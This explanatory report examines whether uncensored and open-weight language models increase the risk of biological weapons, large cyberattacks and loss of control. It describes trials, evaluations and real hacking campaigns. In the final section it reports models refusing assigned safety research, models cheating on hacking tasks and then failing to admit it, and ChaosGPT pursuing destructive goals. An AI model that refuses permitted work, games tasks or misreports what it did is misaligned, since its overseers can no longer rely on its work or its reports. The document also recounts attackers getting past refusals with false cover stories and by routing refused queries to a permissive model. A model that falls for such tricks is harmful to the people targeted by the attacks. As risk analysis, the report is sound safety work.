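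Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, worries more about the models' tone than about the information they provide. In the same NPR story, republished by WXXI News, he said that some uncensored models cheerfully praise a user's plan for a bomb, and that an isolated person might find this encouraging. If he is right, a model could make an attack more likely without telling the attacker anything new. Researchers who only check whether a model's instructions are correct would miss this effect, but investigators could look for it in an attacker's recovered conversations.

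## Whether unrestricted models help people make biological weapons

Researchers study how much a language model would improve an attacker's chance of success by asking volunteers to look up information, write a plan or do harmless laboratory work, since letting them build a biological weapon would be irresponsible. Some of the volunteers can use a model and the others cannot. In the early experiments, volunteers produced only written answers. In a later one, novices worked in a laboratory for two months. The results suggested that the models of mid-2025 helped them a little, but did not rule out that the models made no difference.

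### An uncensored Llama 2

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) gave 17 volunteers two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. One was Meta's ordinary chatbot. The other was an uncensored version that had cost about $200 to make and that the researchers had then given some training on virology papers. The volunteers ranged from people who knew no biology to graduate students in synthetic biology. They had one to three hours to find out how to obtain a virus that had caused a past pandemic, and they had to pretend to have murderous intentions and make them obvious.

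The ordinary version almost always refused. The uncensored one nearly always tried to answer, sometimes after a remark about ethics, and all but one of the volunteers found it much more helpful. Nobody collected enough information to obtain the virus, although one person came very close. The researchers could get all the necessary information from the uncensored model in less than an hour, but they already knew which answers were false.

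The experiment shows that the uncensored model was more useful than the ordinary one, but it had no group with only a search engine, so it doesn't show that the model was more useful than the internet. Gopal and colleagues reply that they never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere. They think ease matters because people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. That is plausible, but they didn't measure whether anyone became more willing to try.

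Having the volunteers announce their intentions also made the ordinary model's refusals look more effective than they are. The researchers did this to imitate a future model whose refusals almost never fail. A real attacker would hide the purpose of the questions and would probably get more out of the ordinary model than these volunteers did.

### Two trials with an internet-only group

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an experiment that included the missing comparison between people with and without a language model. RAND, an American policy research organisation, recruited 12 teams of three researchers to play a doomsday cult, a terrorist group or a private military company. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one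 of two language models from the summer of 2023.

Eight experts then scored the plans from 1 to 9, four of them for biology and four for practical operations. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two scores, which is lower than an ordinary average when a plan is strong in one respect and weak in the other. For example, a plan with scores of 9 and 1 gets 3 overall instead of 5.

The plans scored an average of 3.52 without a model and 3.30 with one. If the models had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time, so the gap is not evidence that they made the plans worse. No plan was good enough to carry out. Mouton and colleagues suggest that such attacks may simply be hard, and the historical record fits that. In a database of nearly 210,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, 36 involved a biological weapon, and their median death toll was zero.

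The experiment provides little evidence about uncensored models, because both models still had their safeguards. One refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to searching the internet, and users of the other lost time getting around its refusals and checking its facts.

The results of three extra teams weakly suggested that who is on a team matters more than whether it has a model. Two of the teams had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of the 15, even though both teams had a model. The third team, which was skilled at getting past refusals, received the highest score, though only four experts marked its plan. The researchers attributed the score to the team's careful reading of scientific papers.

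*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024), published in the same month, describes a larger trial with individuals instead of teams. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a special version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students used the ordinary one.

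The company asked everyone to complete five written research tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. The tasks typically took about three hours in total, and two people didn't finish in the time allowed. A virologist marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used a model, and a second expert checked the marks.

| | Gain in accuracy with GPT-4 | Gain in completeness with GPT-4 |
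|---|---|---|
| Biologists, GPT-4 without refusals | 0.88 points | 0.82 points |
| Students, ordinary GPT-4 | 0.25 points | 0.41 points |

None of these gains was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect anything except very large effects. The biologists' bigger gains could be due to the missing refusals or to their greater knowledge, which may have helped them ask better questions or recognise good answers more often. Since the two groups differed in both ways, nobody can tell which difference mattered.

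The gain in completeness may also be partly an illusion, because models write long answers, whereas people who search the internet don't always write down every detail they find. OpenAI reported that detailed papers on even quite dangerous pathogens were easier to find online than it had expected, which supports the argument that attackers don't lack information.

### Expert-level exams

By 2025 the models were much better, and researchers had written harder tests for them. The Virology Capabilities Test contains 279 questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and left out explicitly hazardous material. The model answers the questions itself, rather than helping volunteers, and its score can be compared with those of human virologists.

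OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of specialists on this test, a result the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. More recently, the *Beam Model Technical Report* placed Beam among the highest scorers, though only on the 107 questions that don't require looking at a picture. The human scores also need careful interpretation, because each expert answered only a selection of questions suited to their speciality.

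A high score shows that a model has useful knowledge, but not that a novice could use it. Refusals hardly affect the score because the questions are harmless. OpenAI judged that o3 fell below its "High" level in biology, which concerns meaningful help for novices. So the company thought a model could outscore nearly every specialist on an exam and still give a malicious novice only limited help. Both could be true, so an exam score alone doesn't establish how dangerous a model is.

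### The most dangerous gpt-oss OpenAI could make

When deciding whether to release gpt-oss's weights, OpenAI compared the model with o3. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker with more than a million dollars for computing could make gpt-oss. They produced a version that refused almost nothing, then went well beyond ordinary uncensoring by training it further on biology and giving it a web browser.

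The altered gpt-oss beat a refusal-free o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. It was generally about as good as open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, or slightly better. SecureBio ran its own tests, including the virology exam, and found it similar to o3 on average and about three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's model with a browser.

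OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the High level, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

Training an open-weight model to be as dangerous as possible is a better way to assess its risk than checking how often the released version refuses. But Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss without human participants, so they measured the model's knowledge rather than what people could do with it. They also point out that they didn't give rival models the same dangerous training, so those models' true abilities were higher than their scores suggest. This makes the release of gpt-oss look less important, but it also means that the models already on the internet were more dangerous than they looked.

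OpenAI was also judging its own product against a threshold it had set itself. gpt-oss may not have been far below that threshold, since the company was by then treating another of its systems, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The finding applies to gpt-oss, not to later open-weight models. A much stronger model such as Kimi K3 would need to be tested in the same way before anyone could draw the same conclusion about it.

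### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested much more directly whether language models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

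The models ran without the filters that normally screen biology questions. They may still have been trained to refuse some requests, so they were not necessarily uncensored. But the participants were doing ordinary laboratory work with a harmless virus, so refusals probably didn't hinder them much.

Five tasks represented the skills that someone would need to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received only laboratory safety training and, before they were assigned to groups, four hours of training on how to use language models. They had to find their own methods and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

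The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference means very little, because two more successes among the model users would have put them ahead.

The models seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model users succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The model users also grew their cells about six days sooner. In 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across the later tasks, a larger share of the model users succeeded.

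Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups said YouTube was the most useful resource.

The trial gave participants a laboratory and materials. A real attacker would have to find both, and would also have to combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial therefore measured only help with skills. An association of AI companies helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

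### What an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 means

Model users were 0.79 times as likely as the other group to finish the core tasks, but so few people finished that this estimate is extremely uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with models making success about a quarter as likely or more than two and a half times as likely.

The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would finish with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. The experts and practised forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% with the internet alone and 27% with models. Because so few people succeeded, a trial of this size would probably have found no significant difference even if models had doubled the odds of finishing. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that large.

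Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and in people's ability. They estimated that a language model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range if the statistical model is right.

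Suppose that 20% of novices succeed at some task with the internet alone. This invented starting point shows how much the interval covers.

| How many times as likely success is with a model | Share who succeed with a model |
|---|---|
| 0.74 (bottom of the interval) | 15% |
| 1 (no effect) | 20% |
| 1.42 (best estimate) | 28% |
| 2.62 (top of the interval) | 52% |

In the bottom row of the table, with the model's help, about half of people complete a task that most would otherwise fail. In the top row, the model makes people slightly worse at the task, perhaps by wasting their time or misleading them. The interval includes both of these effects and no effect, so the trial doesn't settle whether the models helped.

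The statistical model gives a probability of about 85% that language models helped at least a little. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is less trustworthy than the comparison they registered in advance.

Amodei suggested that models may have been doubling or tripling the chance of success by mid-2025. He wasn't referring to these five tasks, so the comparison is loose, but doubling lies well inside the trial's interval and tripling lies just outside it. The trial is fairly strong evidence that the models of that summer did not turn ordinary students into capable virologists within two months, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

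### Why exams, plans and laboratory work disagree

Hong and colleagues chose models partly for their high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, but these models were of modest use, at best, to novices in the laboratory.

Part of the explanation is that a virologist wrote the exam questions, using the right technical terms and including the details that matter. A novice whose cell cultures are dying may not know which details matter, or even that anything is wrong. Novices are also worse at noticing when an answer is false.

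Small error rates compound over a long procedure. Suppose a model gives good advice 90% of the time, and a procedure involves ten decisions, any of which can ruin it if wrong. A novice who follows all the advice has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of getting all ten right. An expert who catches half of the mistakes gets each decision right 95% of the time, and so has about a 60% chance. The model's exam score would be 90% in both cases.

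Written plans are a test that falls between exams and laboratory work. People take part, so a plan depends on what they ask the model and which answers they believe, but nobody tries to carry it out. A mistake that would kill the cells in a laboratory doesn't lower the plan's score if no marker notices it.

The laboratory trial also complicates the usual argument about tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on hands-on skill, yet more than half of the novices with only the internet managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder. It required picking the right genetic sequences and materials, and the models often suggested wrong ones. Model users asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

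This result may not hold as models improve. Better models might do little to help novices who fail because they are clumsy, but some of the failures came from models giving wrong answers to technical questions, which developers are trying hard to fix. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology already make fewer of these errors, and they warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that advanced models could do.

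More practice with models might help too, though the evidence is mixed. Models can examine pictures of an experiment, but four in ten of the model users never uploaded any. However, heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone may not be enough.

The experiments also differ in whether the models had safeguards, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of removing refusals.

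| Experiment | Internet-only group | Safeguards on the models |
|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | No | One version with refusals, one without |
| Mouton and colleagues | Yes | On |
| OpenAI | Yes | On for students, no refusals for biologists |
| Hong and colleagues | Yes | Outer filters off |

None of these experiments randomly assigned similar people to use the internet alone, a model with refusals, or the same model without them. Such a trial would show how much of the added danger comes from access to a capable model and how much from removing its refusals. If most of the danger comes from access, removing refusals matters less than either side tends to assume, because an attacker could get most of the help from the restricted model by asking innocent-looking questions.

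### Help for skilled users

A model that does little for a novice may help a trained scientist more, although the scientist also needs less help. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers already have the laboratory skills to assemble one well-known kind of virus. A model useful only to people with such training would still be useful to a large group, although hardly any of them want to hurt anyone.

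Anthropic no longer rules out that its models could meaningfully help sophisticated users with dangerous research. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), the company writes that tests clearly showed its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well below that level, so it aimed its safeguards mainly at novices who might try to recreate known weapons. It writes that the evidence about its current models is no longer certain and that "we cannot make that same assurance".

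Anthropic is admitting that it doesn't know whether the models help, which is weaker than finding that they do. Still, an uncensored model would matter most in this situation, because Anthropic is describing what its models can do and relying on safeguards to limit who benefits.

Anthropic banned the accounts in the five cases in the same document, but Claude had already done a good deal of work in some of those cases. Press reports described all five as attempts that Anthropic had blocked.

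In one case, a service secretly supplied American models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to study how a virus could become more dangerous. The operators then set up the service to send any question Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the operators' accounts, but the operators returned within days.

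In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a virus that might be able to start a pandemic. The filter on Anthropic's better models limited the researcher to its weakest ones, and the company estimates that these provided mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. But a different user had Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, draft a complete grant application about a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour. The filter allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

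The remaining two cases involved toxins, in research mostly presented as a search for medicines. Claude helped with almost all of it. Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge whether a professional's research into new molecules was well meant. Anthropic doubts that any filter could judge that reliably.

Nobody outside these projects knows what they were for. Anthropic regards the cases as evidence that state-backed scientists of concern are evading its controls. It doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm or that the cases show an imminent biological threat. In 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

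Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the document before its release, went further and called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. He may be right, but Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so readers can't check his interpretation against the scientists' other work. The published details could fit either a weapons programme or legitimate research by people who wanted a better model than they could get in their own countries.

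The first service does show that refusals bother some skilled users enough that they build software to get around them. These users would presumably welcome an uncensored model as good as Claude. The danger would depend on what the model did for them. Saving a virologist a week of writing grant applications would add little to what the laboratory could already do. But a model that chose better experiments than the virologist would have chosen could bring a dangerous result years closer, and none of the trials with novices would have revealed that risk.

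## Whether unrestricted models make large cyberattacks possible

A model's ability to help with hacking is easier to test than its ability to help with biological weapons. A novice with a model's advice still has to grow a virus by hand, but a model connected to the right software can carry out a cyberattack itself, so researchers can build an imitation of a company's network and see how far the model gets. Real attacks also leave records that security companies can study.

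This evidence shows fairly clearly that models without effective refusals help hackers break into more organisations. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could cause a catastrophe, because most of the known attacks were espionage.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with GLM-5.2, an older Chinese open-weight model, and with the leading American closed models.

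The first test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The test uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. A model earns credit in stages, starting with making the faulty software crash. At the last stage, the exploit can run any code, which gives an attacker full control of the target.

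The second test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Attacking it requires 32 steps across four sub-networks and about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave each model a foothold inside the network and a limit of 100 million tokens.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
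| Flaws that led to full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

*Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, published by The Decoder, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against 76.2% for the model it was compared with. Kimi K3 earned all its points in the earlier stages, so the gap in scores understates how far behind it was. Crashing a browser is only a nuisance, but an attacker with full control can steal data or install software.

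In the network test, Kimi K3 got just over halfway through the attack on average, but it completed the attack in one of its ten runs. The two strongest American models completed it in six and seven runs out of ten.

Ten runs are too few to measure reliability well. A model that finished 30% of its attempts over the long run would have about a 15% chance of finishing at most one of ten. An attacker can also try again, and if each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success.

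UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directs it to and gets it into the network first.

### Unrestricted without alteration

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had to switch off the outer safeguards on the American models to test what those models could do, but could use Kimi K3 as Moonshot supplied it. A mainstream model can therefore be uncensored in one field without anyone removing its refusals, and surveys of altered models will miss it.

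The American scores in the table are for models that ordinary customers can't use in the form tested, whereas anyone can use Kimi K3 as tested. The gap in practical usefulness to a hacker may therefore be smaller than the gap in ability.

Another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was just as compliant when the security company Irregular tested it in 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. It refused none and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Two months earlier, Kimi K3 had become the first open-weight model to complete any of Irregular's scenarios. In separate assessments of closed models, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon completed twelve of twelve, though the scenarios weren't identical.

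Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 refused openly malicious requests but complied with 64% of them when they came with a misleading cover story. Developers face a difficult choice because security testers need much the same help as attackers, and a model that helps anyone who claims to be a tester will also help criminals.

Tests of this kind can overstate a model's ability. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in publicly available software, code memorized during training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. The model might do worse on private software that was not in its training data.

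But open-weight models have also worked outside simulations. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in real networks belonging to government agencies, banks and airlines. The flaws were found so that the networks' owners could fix them, and finding a flaw is only part of an attack.

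### A network with nobody defending it

The Last Ones has no defenders to watch the network or change stolen passwords, and no security software to cut off infected machines, so a model can set off any number of alarms without penalty. The designers also built in a route to the goal, whereas a real network may not have one that the attacker can find.

Defenders would matter most to an attacker who relies on repeated attempts. The 65% figure above assumes that a failed attempt wastes only computing time. In a well-run company, the first failure might alert security staff, who could close the route before the second. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face with their safeguards off, for example, the company detected and contained them, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026).

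In other ways, the simulation makes attacks harder than they would be in reality. Real hackers can help when a model gets stuck, or supply stolen passwords. They can also use more tokens. In one real intrusion in October 2026, the agents that planned the attack read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the simulation's limit.

### Attacks since 2025

The best-known case involved a closed model. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude to attack about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The hackers got Claude to help by posing as professionals doing authorised tests, according to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025). Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, although some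 of the passwords it reported obtaining didn't work.

BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) reports that the group got into only a small number of its targets. Jason Van der Schyff, one of the analysts in ASPI's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), thought the operators' skill at getting past safeguards explained the incident better than any unusual power in the model. Claude's refusals failed, but Anthropic eventually detected the activity through monitoring, banned the accounts and notified the victims.

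In July 2026 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an early attempt by a Chinese-speaking hacker to have an agent running on DeepSeek, an open-weight model, choose targets and attack them. All of the agent's attacks failed, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026). The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and succeeded three times.

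The hacker used DeepSeek's hosted service, not a downloaded copy, so DeepSeek could in principle have noticed the activity and closed the account. Open weights mattered less in this case than the fact that the model complied with the hacker's requests.

Later attackers had more success. In August and September 2026, one person or a small team used Cairn, a free security-testing tool, against at least 19 organisations, including chip companies, defence bodies and human rights groups. The tool ran on GLM-5.2 and two DeepSeek models, none of which refused. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that the attackers broke into or took data from 10 of the organisations, often after typing little more than a web address and a one-line goal. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only in June, according to Axios' *China's new open-source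 model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

In October a Chinese-linked group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used another tool, ARTEX, against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, and a human operator gave instructions at important points, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of these organisations. Its figure of about 140 compromised organisations includes cases where it had only moderate confidence that the attack had worked, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

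| Campaign | Main models | Organisations attacked | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Claude (closed) | About 30 | A small number |
| Cairn, August and September 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek (open-weight) | At least 19 | 10 |
| ARTEX, October 2026 | Mostly DeepSeek (open-weight) | More than 200 | 9 confirmed, about 140 estimated |

The table doesn't show that open-weight models are better at hacking than Claude was. The attackers chose different targets, the models were newer, and the security companies counted breaches in different ways.

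The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* says officials also suspect Chinese-linked hackers of using ARTEX to breach US government systems, including networks that the CIA and FBI use. China denies this. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that the CIA system was unclassified and that investigators haven't established whether the hackers obtained especially sensitive information. The FBI had issued a public alert about ARTEX in November, but didn't connect it to these breaches.

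### More attacks of a familiar kind

Most of these attackers used old techniques. In the Cairn campaign, they exploited weak passwords, badly configured websites and flaws that victims could already have fixed. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their complexity. The US government's cybersecurity agency similarly warned in December that tools like ARTEX increase "the speed and scale of intrusions", according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*.

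The increase still matters because a less skilful attacker can do more damage in total by attacking more organisations. CrowdStrike said a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. As an invented example, suppose a small team working by hand can attack five organisations in a fortnight, with a 40% chance of getting into each. It can expect two breaches. If agents let the same team attack 200 organisations with a 10% chance each, it can expect 20.

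The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. It's harder to say how much of the increase is due to missing refusals. Charles Li, the firm's chief analyst, said Chinese hackers want Western models but find that the models' safeguards take much more effort to get around. This is good evidence that refusals make some difference to skilled attackers.

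However, TeamT5 had recorded no attacks with Kimi K3, which the researchers thought was too expensive for hackers to run. Hackers' choice of model therefore seems to depend on price as well as on whether the model will comply. Google has found that hackers can also get Western models through intermediaries who sell anonymous access. If every open-weight model started refusing to hack tomorrow, some of these groups would probably go back to deceiving closed models, at greater cost and with more risk of being caught.

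The main advantage of a closed model is that its developer can cut off an attacker. Anthropic could shut out GTG-1002 once it noticed the attack, but Z.ai couldn't shut out a group running GLM-5.2 on the group's own server.

### From a break-in to a catastrophe

A serious breach can still fall far short of catastrophe. The Cairn attackers gained access to the records of more than a million members of an American teachers' union. If each exposed record led to a loss of $100 (an invented figure), the total would be about $100 million, a tenth of the damage that California's SB 53 requires for a catastrophe.

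Under the law, it also matters whether an AI system acted without meaningful human oversight. Courts might disagree about whether an operator who types a one-line goal and leaves is providing that oversight.

Cyberattacks can cause damage on this scale without AI. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware that spread by itself from Ukraine to companies around the world and destroyed their data. The usual estimate of the damage is about $10 billion. That is ten times SB 53's threshold but a twentieth of $200 billion, the lowest amount OpenAI's phrase "hundreds of billions" could mean.

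To kill many people, a hacker would normally have to interfere with something physical, such as a power grid, a water supply or hospital equipment. At a utility, the hacker would have to get beyond the office network to the machines that control the equipment, understand those machines well enough to do damage, and overcome separate safety systems and staff who can take manual control. The damage would also have to last, since most places can cope with a power cut of a few hours.

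Models seem to be weaker at attacking industrial control systems, which UK AISI tests in a second simulation called Cooling Tower. No model had completed it when the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, according to Digital Today, although GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. This evidence is already old, and newer models may have done better.

Scale is another obstacle. An attack might be catastrophic only if it disabled three particular power companies at once. If a hacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking into each, the chance of breaking into all three is 0.1%, no matter how many other organisations the hacker attacks.

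But the chances may not be independent. If all three companies use software with the same unknown flaw, one exploit could work against all of them, and the chance of breaching all three could be close to 10%. NotPetya did so much damage partly because many companies had the same weaknesses. A model that can find and exploit new flaws in widely used software is therefore much more dangerous than one that uses old techniques against many targets.

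In tests in July, Kimi K3 never gained full control, even though the testers told it where each flaw was. The leading American models did so for about half of the flaws, so an uncensored model as capable as those would be a much more plausible cause of catastrophe. UK AISI has warned that the growing abilities of open-weight models create a lasting and irreversible risk of misuse.

A large cyberattack would still require an attacker who wants to cause that much damage. Spies usually prefer to stay hidden, and most criminals want money. Many experts believe that China has placed hackers inside critical networks so that it could disrupt them in a war, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*. Such a government already has trained hackers, and political restraint probably does more to prevent an attack than any model's refusals. Uncensored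 models would make a larger difference to a group that wants destruction but lacks the skill, if the models become good enough to provide that skill.

### Why Anthropic and OpenAI limited access

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it feared that people would misuse the model's hacking abilities, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Refusals alone might not have prevented this, since the hacking group GTG-1002 had got past Claude's refusals by pretending to be security testers.

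Danger explains Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from most customers better than ordinary brand protection does. Exploit code doesn't make embarrassing headlines the way a racist chatbot does, and a company loses sales by withholding its best model. Anthropic may also have gained from the decision, because calling a model too dangerous to release makes the model sound impressive and the company look responsible. Independent tests support the claim that Mythos was unusually capable, but not that it was unique. On UK AISI's hardest hacking tasks, it succeeded 68.6% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5.5 (71.4%), which OpenAI made generally available.

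OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical cyber level in September 2026 because it judged the model able to find and exploit unknown flaws largely by itself, which is the ability most relevant to a catastrophe. The company gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities. Astra succeeded in nine of Irregular's ten scenarios, which is some outside evidence that it is very capable but doesn't establish that it meets OpenAI's definition of Critical.

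Danger is again the better explanation for the Critical rating, because the rating brought stricter requirements and fewer customers for the most advanced features. But OpenAI's interests overlap with the public's here too. Fear of liability may have played a part, as with the biology filters, and the rating may attract the security firms that OpenAI later chose as customers for GPT-6 Cyber. Neither motive would make much sense if the model were bad at hacking.

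Such limits may also slow the spread of hacking skills to open-weight models. A White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 is worse at hacking than at other subjects. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the copied answers would not have covered them. The accusation is unproven, and Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking.

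If the limits slow open-weight models, they may not do so for long. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress how dangerous open-weight models are, but this result also makes its own restriction look less effective. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, judged GLM-5.3 to be still some months behind the leading American systems. One test can't show that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos overall, but this one suggests that anyone can now download part of the ability Anthropic was trying to keep from the public.

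## Whether removing refusals makes loss of control more likely

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop or reverse. Amodei's proposed tests for "alignment" risks are aimed partly at this danger. It differs from the hacking campaigns of 2025 and 2026, in which a person wanted the attack and a model did much of the work. An uncensored model is not necessarily more likely to get out of control, even though it has fewer restraints, because obeying anyone who gives it instructions is very different from disobeying its operators.

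### Obeying anyone and obeying no one

Suppose someone tells an uncensored model to write malware, then tells it to delete the file. A model that follows instructions faithfully will do both. It is dangerous because of what people may ask it to do, but its operator still controls it.

Refusal training deliberately makes a model less obedient. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused safety-related work they had been assigned. For the operator, these refusals are disobedience. They are usually safe, because a model that refuses does nothing, but they could be a nuisance if the work was meant to make a dangerous system safer.

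A model that refuses harmful requests can still choose a harmful way to carry out a harmless one. UK AISI counts it as cheating when a model does something prohibited or outside its task's scope to succeed. Every model the institute tested on hacking tasks sometimes tried to cheat, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, though both come from companies that train their models to refuse. The models often failed to admit the cheating afterwards, and UK AISI adds that they often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning either.

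Removing refusals might still lead to loss of control. A user could tell a model to cause harm autonomously, the training that removes refusals could also make the model's other behaviour worse, or a capable agent without safeguards could do more than an ordinary task calls for.

### ChaosGPT and what agents can do now

In April 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT with Auto-GPT, a free program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. The user's goals for it included destroying humanity and establishing global dominance. ChaosGPT searched the web for destructive weapons, settled on the Soviet Union's largest nuclear bomb, and posted threats on Twitter. It tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused to help. Twitter suspended the account, and nobody was hurt.

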